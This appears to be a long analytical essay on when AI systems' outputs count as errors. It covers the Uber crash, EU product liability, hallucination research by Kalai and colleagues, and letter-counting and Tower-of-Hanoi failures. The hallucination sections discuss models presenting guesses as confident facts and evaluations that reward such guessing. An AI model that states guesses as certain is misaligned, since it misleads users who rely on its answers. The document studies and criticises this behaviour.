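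The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. At that speed, the car would cover roughly 110 metres before the impact, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30. But the system first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched between the two before classifying her for a time as a bicycle. Investigators found that it never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

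The changing labels also made the system's predictions of her path unreliable, because it stopped using her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It treated her at some moments as a stationary object and at others as moving along the next lane, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such an emergency, because they were worried that false alarms would make the car brake for no reason. They had also limited how hard it could brake. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It did this 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

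The software behaved as designed. The missing category, the discarded positions and the one-second wait were all properties the engineers had built in or left in. In ISO 21448's terms, the specification was insufficient, and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was the triggering condition. The system still failed at its purpose of driving safely on a public road.

The Volvo already had a safer alternative in its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with that braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. An American court assessing the design would have found this evidence useful, although a simulation cannot prove what would have happened that night.

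The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. Uber had relied on her to brake in emergencies, so one could count her as part of the system and say that this part did stop doing its job. But the investigators also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Because of that tendency, a design that depends on constant attention from someone with almost nothing to do has a foreseeable weakness of its own.

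Herzberg had not bought the car or agreed to take part in a test. The investigators listed her crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor, which might have reduced any compensation a court awarded. Still, people often cross roads where they should not, and they can expect that a driver who sees them in time will brake. It is hard to see why they should expect less of an automated car just because its designers left them out of the specification.

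### Expectations that are too low, too high or for sale

People's expectations can be a poor guide to what they should get. The test in an earlier American Restatement, from 1965, was whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. If people became used to transcription models that garbled one dose in a hundred, a model with that error rate would meet their expectations, and its maker would benefit from the industry's poor reputation. Expectations can also be too high. Patients who believe that computers never make mistakes might count every misreading as a failure, even if the model makes half as many as the typists it replaced.

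Supporters can answer that Article 7 refers to what people are *entitled* to expect. A company may not sell something dangerous just because the public is resigned to the danger, nor must it deliver perfection because many people wrongly believe in it. But a court then needs another way to decide what people are entitled to. It will probably consider how serious the danger is, whether the company could have reduced it and what that would have cost, as American courts do when they compare designs. The critics are right that expectations matter much less than the wording suggests. However, their objection does not restore the design as the standard, because each of these considerations can count against the design.

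Sometimes the public has no relevant expectations. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver had broken her ankles when a collision pushed a wheel of her car into the floor beneath her feet. The Supreme Court of California said that ordinary people may expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but do not know from experience how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. In such cases, it said, juries should weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Most patients likewise have no idea how accurate a digit classifier should be, though they do know that a pharmacy should not receive an order for 1 mg when the doctor wrote 7 mg.

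Marketing is a further difficulty, because companies help to create the expectations that courts later use to judge them. This is fair when a company promises too much, since it should expect people to believe its advertisements. It would be less fair if a company could lower the standard by promising little, especially for a patient who never saw the brochure that persuaded the hospital to buy the model. The directive limits this by referring to the public at large, and a recital on warnings adds that listing possible side effects is not enough to avoid liability.

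She did not agree to the contract either, and under Article 15 of the European Union's directive, a contract cannot limit what a company owes to an injured person. If the hospital had accepted one misread dose in ten thousand, that figure might settle its own dispute with the maker, but it would not bind her. The maker also could not reduce its liability to her by arguing that a pharmacist should have caught the mistake, because Article 13 rules out such a reduction when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage.

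The order for 1 mg is incorrect because the doctor wrote 7, whatever the public expects. Public expectations bear on whether the model failed as a product. Patients are entitled to expect that a dose-copying model will not turn a legible 7 into a 1 without warning, especially when its maker knows that this happens and could have such digits referred to a pharmacist. A court applying the new directive would therefore have good reason to find the model defective. If the low dose harmed the patient, the maker would have to compensate her without proof of negligence. If a pharmacist had corrected the order in time, the model would be just as defective, but she would have no damage to claim for. If the 7 had been too smudged for any pharmacist to read, the public could expect the model only to flag it for a person to check, not to read it correctly.

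## Whether false statements by language models are errors if training explains them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of its training, by predicting each next word in a huge collection of text. Such models sometimes make false statements in fluent, confident prose. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) calls these hallucinations, which it defines as plausible but false statements. In one example, OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and got three different dates, all wrong.

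Most people would call those dates errors. The argument that they are not errors is much like the maker's reply to the hospital:

1. The makers built the model to produce likely text.
2. The false sentence was likely text.
3. So the model did what its makers built it to do, and nothing went wrong.

The conclusion also requires the premise that nothing goes wrong when a system does what its makers built it to do. Even philosophers such as Floridi and colleagues, who deny that software malfunctions, would reject that premise, because they attribute errors in such cases to the designers.

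The first premise describes pretraining better than it describes a finished chatbot, because companies want a chatbot to do more than produce likely text. After pretraining, they train the model further to answer questions and avoid falsehoods, and they use tests to choose which version to release.

The second premise is ambiguous, because a sentence can be likely according to the model or likely in the text the model learned to predict. A popular misconception may be likely in both senses, since many web pages repeat it. But if no text gives a wrong birthday for Kalai, a perfect predictor of that text would never produce one. The model gives wrong dates some probability only because it has not learned the right one, so the false birthdays it gave for him are shortcomings even by the standard of predicting text.

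A model's false statement can be avoidable even if, as a defender of the model could argue, no predictor could have done better with the same data. If the training text omits Kalai's birthday, the best prediction gives every date about the same probability. That prediction is not false, just as a forecast of a 30 percent chance of breaking was not false about a machine part that broke. The software makes a false statement only when it picks one date and presents it as a fact. Its makers could have had it say "I don't know" instead.

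### "By design" as a defence and as an accusation

Many writers agree that hallucination results from how large language models (LLMs) work, but draw opposite conclusions. The idea appears in the title of a one-page item in *Nature* by Dumit and Roepstorff (2025), *AI hallucinations are a feature of LLM design, not a bug*. Calling hallucination a feature does not settle whether anyone may complain about it, because people can object to features too.

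*The Hallucination Problem*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, questions whether hallucination is a flaw that needs fixing. It argues that language models are meant to model how people use language, not to be encyclopedias or databases of facts.

The best argument for this defence is that true and false answers come from the same process. A model performs the same kind of calculation whether someone asks for the capital of France or for an obscure birthday, so there is no broken part to replace. Its ability to write new sentences also makes it useful for drafting and fiction. On this account, a person who treats its output as a database entry is misusing it, as the hospital did when it used a model designed for printed prescriptions on handwritten ones.

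The defence works well for a pretrained model that a company gives to researchers as a text predictor, but badly for a chatbot that it offers to the public for answering questions. The company has encouraged people to use the chatbot as a source of facts, so it can't easily say that they alone chose to use it that way.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu used the same idea to criticize ChatGPT in a 2023 opinion piece for Undark, *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. They argue that ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars was not a malfunction, because the program is designed to make up plausible replies and guesses when its training data doesn't cover a question. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. They think "confabulation", the psychiatric term for unknowingly filling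 a gap in memory with a false recollection, is closer. But in medicine both words refer to the results of a malfunction.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it, a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit need not be false, because the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A salesman who recites technical terms he has never looked up may happen to get them all right, but his customer is still mistaken in thinking that he is trying to inform her.

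Bergstrom and Ogbunu answer the objection that a program cannot mislead anyone about its intentions because it has none. They say the intent can belong to its creators, who design it to impress or persuade people without taking care to make it truthful. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that language models clearly meet at least one of two definitions of bullshit. The weaker definition requires only a lack of concern for the truth, and the stronger also requires an attempt to mislead people about what one is doing. A program that cannot be concerned with truth meets the weaker definition even if it has no intentions.

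The accusation is strongest against the makers, because a company that sells a chatbot with this design has chosen to sell something that will mislead many of its users.

However, calling a model's output bullshit does not explain what is wrong with its false statements in particular. If the model's indifference to truth makes its output bullshit, its true statements are bullshit too. The criticism is closer to what Buda and colleagues call an error of justification, where a model may give the right answer for a bad reason. It can explain why people should be wary when a chatbot tells them someone's birthday, even if the date is correct.

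The charge that language models are indifferent to the truth is also harder to defend now that companies train them to give correct answers and measure their accuracy. A student who guesses in an exam wants to be right, so she is not indifferent to the truth. But if she writes her guess as though she knew the answer, she misrepresents what she is doing, which is close to Frankfurt's complaint.

### Why prediction produces false statements

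The comparison with exams comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which explains why pretraining leads to hallucinations and why later training has not removed them. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of its four authors have worked for OpenAI.

For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, which favours the model. They then compare producing statements with the apparently easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are false statements picked at random.

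Any language model can do this sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. If E is the number of plausible false statements, one can count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the share of statements above the 1/E threshold in the training text and their share in the model's output. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose average prediction matches how often it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

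The proof considers both ways of misclassifying a statement. If a false statement is classified as valid, the model gives it a probability above 1/E and will produce it at least that often. If a true statement is classified as invalid, the model gives it a low probability, although such statements make up some share of the training text. A calibrated model must produce low-probability statements as often as they occur in that text. Valid ones can account for only a small part of this share, so false ones must make up the rest.

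Suppose a model produces statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people. There are 1,000 possible true statements and 364,000 possible false ones, so the ratio of true to false statements is about 0.3 percent. If the model is perfectly calibrated and misclassifies 10 percent of the statements as true or false, at least 19.7 percent of the birthdays it produces will be false.

A model is bad at telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns, but nobody can work out a birthday from other birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which is that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday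 facts.

This bound depends on facts that the model has seen because they help to estimate how many facts it has not seen, using a method that Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 were the only ones of their species. The chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of later questions will probably concern birthdays that the text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method can get close to this rate, so the bound could not be much higher in their simplified setting.

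Models rarely get the capitals of most countries wrong, which fits the bound because those capitals appear many times in the training text. The bound does not explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles, since published works also tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models themselves may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

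A model can also be too simple for the task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model could not determine whether to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" was not one of those two words. Given that sentence and the same one beginning with "He", it would be wrong at least half the time.

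These results explain why a pretrained model makes false statements at a certain rate, but they do not support the claim that nothing goes wrong. Kalai and colleagues first divide statements into valid ones and errors, without considering the probability the model assigns to them. The proof depends on that division, so citing it to show that a likely falsehood is not an error contradicts one of its premises.

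### Why tests reward guessing

Companies try to remove hallucinations after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that some remain partly because most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none.

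A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and a model is right with probability p. The model's average score is p − (1 − p)L if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering scores better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t should therefore set L to t/(1 − t).

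If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is 80 percent sure of an answer should give it, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

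The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. A pharmacist who asked a chatbot for the usual dose of a drug might want an answer only if it was at least 99 percent likely to be right, which means a penalty of 99 points. Since a model cannot infer the penalty from most test questions, Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question, which they call an open rubric.

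On SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini model answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. Its later GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0 percent correctly, but it gave far fewer wrong answers, 20.8 percent, because it usually abstained. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, which is higher than either model.

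When the questions included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. The older model had apparently looked better because it guessed more rather than because it had learned more facts.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The remedy reduced false answers, but it also lowered all four models' accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71 to 61 percent. A company that judged its models by accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. When the questions specified a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the remedy improved all four models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

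Stating the penalty for wrong answers was not enough by itself. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little at that. They conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of training and testing "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This is a plausible explanation of why models guess, but a wrong guess is still an error, as it is for a student who guesses because a blank earns nothing. Companies also have more freedom than students, because they can decide how much test scores matter when choosing which model to release.

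### Whether hallucination is inevitable

If hallucination were unavoidable in language models, their makers would have a better defence. McKissock (2025) interprets the research by Kalai and colleagues as showing that it is mathematically inevitable, in a post for a university library titled *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*. OpenAI lists this claim among the misconceptions it hopes the same research will correct, and answers that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

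Hackaday's *Your LLM Won't Stop Lying Any Time Soon* (2025) points out that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. The bound on errors matters most for a model calibrated to its training text. If people in that text usually state birthdays with confidence, a calibrated model will state them just as often, whether or not it has learned them. Later training can make it say "I don't know" more often than people do in the text. Kalai and colleagues accept that this makes the model poorly calibrated in their sense, and they think this is the right result.

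Theorems about what computers cannot do are also used to argue that false statements are inevitable, but they only rule out a system that always answers correctly. A system can still avoid falsehoods by abstaining. For example, no program, and therefore no language model, can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop running. But it is easy to write a program that runs another program for an hour, reports "it stops" if it does and otherwise answers "I don't know". This program leaves many questions unanswered but never gives a false answer.

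OpenAI's reply is right, but it doesn't show that a useful system can avoid false statements. A system that always abstains never hallucinates, but nobody would want it. A useful system has to answer when it is fairly confident, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it answers whenever it is at least 75 percent confident, up to a quarter of its answers could be false even if its confidence is well calibrated. It may also be very confident about a misconception that its training text often repeats.

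*New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on how to study AI hallucinations, cites research suggesting that even the best tools produce some false information. This finding shows that hallucination is common in existing systems, but not that every useful system must hallucinate.

Measurements from late 2026 show how much the rate can vary. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalizes models for guessing when they could admit that they do not know (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30,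 its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent.

Artificial Analysis gave rates for four leading models in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and for two more in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Company | Effort setting | Date of report | Wrong answers as a share of responses that were not correct |
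|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 28 October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |

These are all language models and they took the same version of the test, so the wide range suggests that the technology alone does not determine how often a model guesses, and that the rate depends a lot on how a company trains it. Rates have also changed greatly within companies. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, so the rate does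 not always fall as models improve.

Comparisons across the whole year are rough because the firm revised the test in October, replacing some questions and correcting others that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some answers counted as hallucinations before then may therefore have been correct.

A model with a low guessing rate can also give fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that, on the older version of the test, Argon answered 50 percent of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 15 percent. GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent correctly and had a guessing rate of 51 percent. Out of 100 questions, Argon would therefore give about 7.5 wrong answers and Astra about 19.

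With no penalty for wrong answers, Astra scores 63 points and Argon 50. If each wrong answer loses one point, the two models are almost level. If each loses three points, Argon scores about 27 and Astra about 6. Astra may suit someone who wants ideas to check, but the pharmacist would be better off with Argon.

Some tests are now scored in ways that follow part of what Kalai and colleagues recommend. Since October, avoiding hallucination has counted for 5 percent of Artificial Analysis' main index, and accuracy on the same questions for 10 percent. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed another of its indexes so that a confident wrong answer scores less than a hesitant one. If Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives, companies that want high scores on such tests should train their models to guess less.

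### What would settle the dispute

People in this dispute often measure error against different things. CASMI appeals to a narrow purpose, modelling how people use language. Bergstrom and Ogbunu accept the design view, since they deny that the machine malfunctions. But they also complain of a gulf between what these systems do and what the average user understands, which is closer to the view based on public expectations. Hicks and colleagues also start from the design, and criticise it for producing text without regard to whether it is true. Artificial Analysis measures rates. Kalai and colleagues do too, but their penalties make the confidence an answer needs depend on its purpose.

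Evidence can settle some of the disagreements about false statements by language models. Anyone with a reliable record can check whether a birthday given by a model is false. Asking the same question several times can help show whether the model was guessing. Three different birthdays suggest that it had not learned the right one, while the same wrong date each time may point to a mistake in the training text. Comparing models can show whether a company could have reduced guessing and how many right answers it would have lost by doing so.

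Companies' own conduct helps show what a chatbot is for. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI also presents GPT-5's lower hallucination rate as an improvement and says it is working to reduce the rate further. It would have no reason to reduce hallucinations if it wanted its models only to produce likely text.

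A chatbot that answers a factual question with an invented birthday has made an error by OpenAI's own standard, even though training explains why. The chatbot might produce a date in much the same way if a novelist asked it to make up a birthday for a character, but that date would not be an error, because any date would do.

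## Whether a known limitation shows that a wrong answer is no failure of ability

People treat wrong answers as evidence about whoever gave them. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, many users conclude that it cannot count. Its makers may reply that they know what caused the miscount, and that the cause has nothing to do with counting. They would then be accepting that the count was wrong and denying only that the error shows a lack of ability.

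### Competence and performance

This reply relies on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim", so her mistake is a slip in performance. An English speaker who cannot understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence, because he doesn't know the language.

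Psychologists change the test to distinguish a lack of ability from other causes of failure. Infants drop their toys as though they did not know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a lack of ability than a failure to speak would be.

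Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Some image classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but this is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. But limits like this do not explain every failure. Nine image-recognition networks were at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks really did differ from people.

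These cases suggest a counterfactual test: a limitation explains away a failure only if removing it, and nothing else, restores the right answer.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think researchers apply the distinction between performance and ability unevenly. Researchers often suspect that a model succeeded by memorising answers, but seldom ask whether it failed for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. A test may demand an extra skill. Models often do worse when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give the two sentences. A model may also be unable to do enough computation before it answers, like a student doing a long sum without paper. Or one process in a network may interfere with another, as when memorised answers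 block a general method the network has already learned.

People make slips too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore those slips when judging human competence but count similar ones against a model.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, leading language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. Software splits the text into tokens and gives the model a code for each one. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that OpenAI's GPT-4o received "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". The code for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's, so a model has to learn this from its training text.

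Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested this explanation by splitting the same letters into tokens in different ways. They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to count each letter. In one version, the letters ran together, so several shared a token. In another, quotation marks and commas gave each letter its own token. The model either answered at once or wrote down a running count first. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly, out of 1,000 strings of each length.

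| Letters | Running count | 10 to 20 letters | 30 to 40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | No | 30.1% | 6.4% |
| Run together | Yes | 45.7% | 2.0% |
| Separated | No | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| Separated | Yes | 96.8% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters raised accuracy from 45.7 to 96.8 percent on the shorter strings when the model kept a running count. Most of the failures with unseparated letters therefore came from the tokens and were poor evidence that the model could not count. On the longer strings, separating the letters hardly helped unless the model also kept a running count. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model of this type passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can update a count internally. Writing the count down removes that limit.

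They also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a running count. On the longer strings, it counted the a's correctly 50.6 percent of the time when the letters ran together and 91.4 percent when commas separated them. Adding quotation marks lowered accuracy to 87.3 percent, perhaps because they lengthened the model's working.

Other studies suggest that tokens matter less. Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, miscounted letters in 17 percent of them. Its errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (0.50) than with the number of tokens (0.19), and Fu and colleagues conclude that tokens are not the fundamental problem. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, also found only a weak link between tokens and counting errors, though long tokens made it harder for models to find a letter's position in a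 word.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues compared ordinary words, in which letters nearly always share tokens, so they could not test what happens when each letter has its own token. They also told the models to answer directly, without any working. Their results do show that letters are not much harder to count in a word with more tokens, and that repeated letters separately make counting harder.

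Some wrong counts are better evidence that a model lacks the ability to count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small open models scored close to the 33 percent they would get by guessing. Versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen gave the same number, usually 1, for almost every word, so they were probably not counting at all.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, although in November 2025 an extra r or a made-up word could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 or Gemini answer wrongly. It also presents evidence that companies had trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a right answer is also weak evidence about whether a model can count letters.

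Newer models can count much further. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (May 2026) describes a leading model that counted lists of up to 317 items with only a few slips, then abruptly began to fail on longer ones. Another leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), so its failure at 20 with section signs does not show that it could not count to 20.

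### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a much broader claim about ability in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

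To move n disks, one has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. The smallest number of moves, T(n), is therefore 2T(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result embarrassing because a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle.

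The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributed the reported failures to the design of the experiment. Alex Lawsen wrote it largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Some of the failures were mistakes by the graders and others came from limits on output, but many were neither.

The graders made their mistakes on a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original experiment included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure, which is the same kind of mistake as labellers recording a 7 as a 1.

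Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version of their paper, and replied that the models they tested had mostly failed with just three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so those failures still count against the models.

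Output limits explain the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, and the models could produce at most 64,000. Listing all the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, 82,000 for 13, and 328,000 for 15. No model could have written out a complete answer for 15 disks, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

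A list for eight disks, however, needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggested that the models were cutting long answers short. This explanation does not fit the records well, because a model that stops early gives an incomplete list, but the moves in it should still be legal. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40, and with 10 disks it came within the first 100 moves.

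Models failed in two replications where the output limit did not constrain them, so by the counterfactual test, the limit does not explain away these failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models enough output space that they never ran out, and Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still managed only about seven or eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It too began to fail at around eight disks.

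The remaining fault is in the models' working, though it may not be a failure to understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the solution method did not improve accuracy, and concluded that the models could not reliably follow logical steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead proposes that small random errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, it will complete all 31 moves for five disks 73 percent of the time, but the figure falls to 28 percent for seven disks and 8 percent for eight. Accuracy therefore seems to collapse as disks are added, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

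In that work, models had to give the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order to rule out memorised solutions, and the results fitted the error formula. But a constant error rate does not explain everything in Apple's records. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the model still collapsed at eight disks, so that randomness cannot be the whole cause.

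Whether accumulated slips show a lack of ability depends on which ability is meant. Someone who makes one mistake in every hundred moves may understand the method perfectly but cannot reliably carry out 255 moves. *LEAD* (2026) helps separate these abilities by supplying the strategy and requiring models to write down each move and the resulting position. One can then see whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

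Lawsen later said he had never intended his reply as a genuine rebuttal, according to The Decoder's *AI response paper was just a joke*. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had meant it as "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that many serious submissions were of similar quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the admission to dismiss the reply as an error-ridden joke. The reply did contain errors, some of which Lawsen corrected, but its point about the impossible puzzles was right whatever he had intended.

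### Where the counterfactual test breaks down

It can be hard to remove a limitation without also changing the task. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Asking for a program avoided the output limit, but it also meant that the models didn't have to work through the moves. Programs for this puzzle are common online, so the models may have reproduced one from their training text. Their success therefore doesn't show that they could have carried out the program's steps themselves.

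Shojaee and colleagues did not allow programs or other tools for a similar reason. They compare themselves to a teacher who makes students solve integrals by hand because she wants to assess their understanding and already has the answers. Lawrence Chan, who reproduced some of Apple's results for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when chatbots come with software for running code. Both positions are reasonable because one concerns the language model alone and the other concerns the model with its tools. A company that sells a chatbot with such tools may count what the whole product can do, but should not credit the language model alone with the result.

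Limitations can also act together. In Zhang and colleagues' longer strings, separating the letters raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and using a running count without separating the letters lowered it. Under a strict reading of the test, neither limitation explains the failures, yet removing both raised accuracy from 6.4 to 56.1 percent. It therefore makes sense to test removing limitations together as well as one at a time. But each extra change makes it more likely that the researchers have helped the model as well as removed an obstacle.

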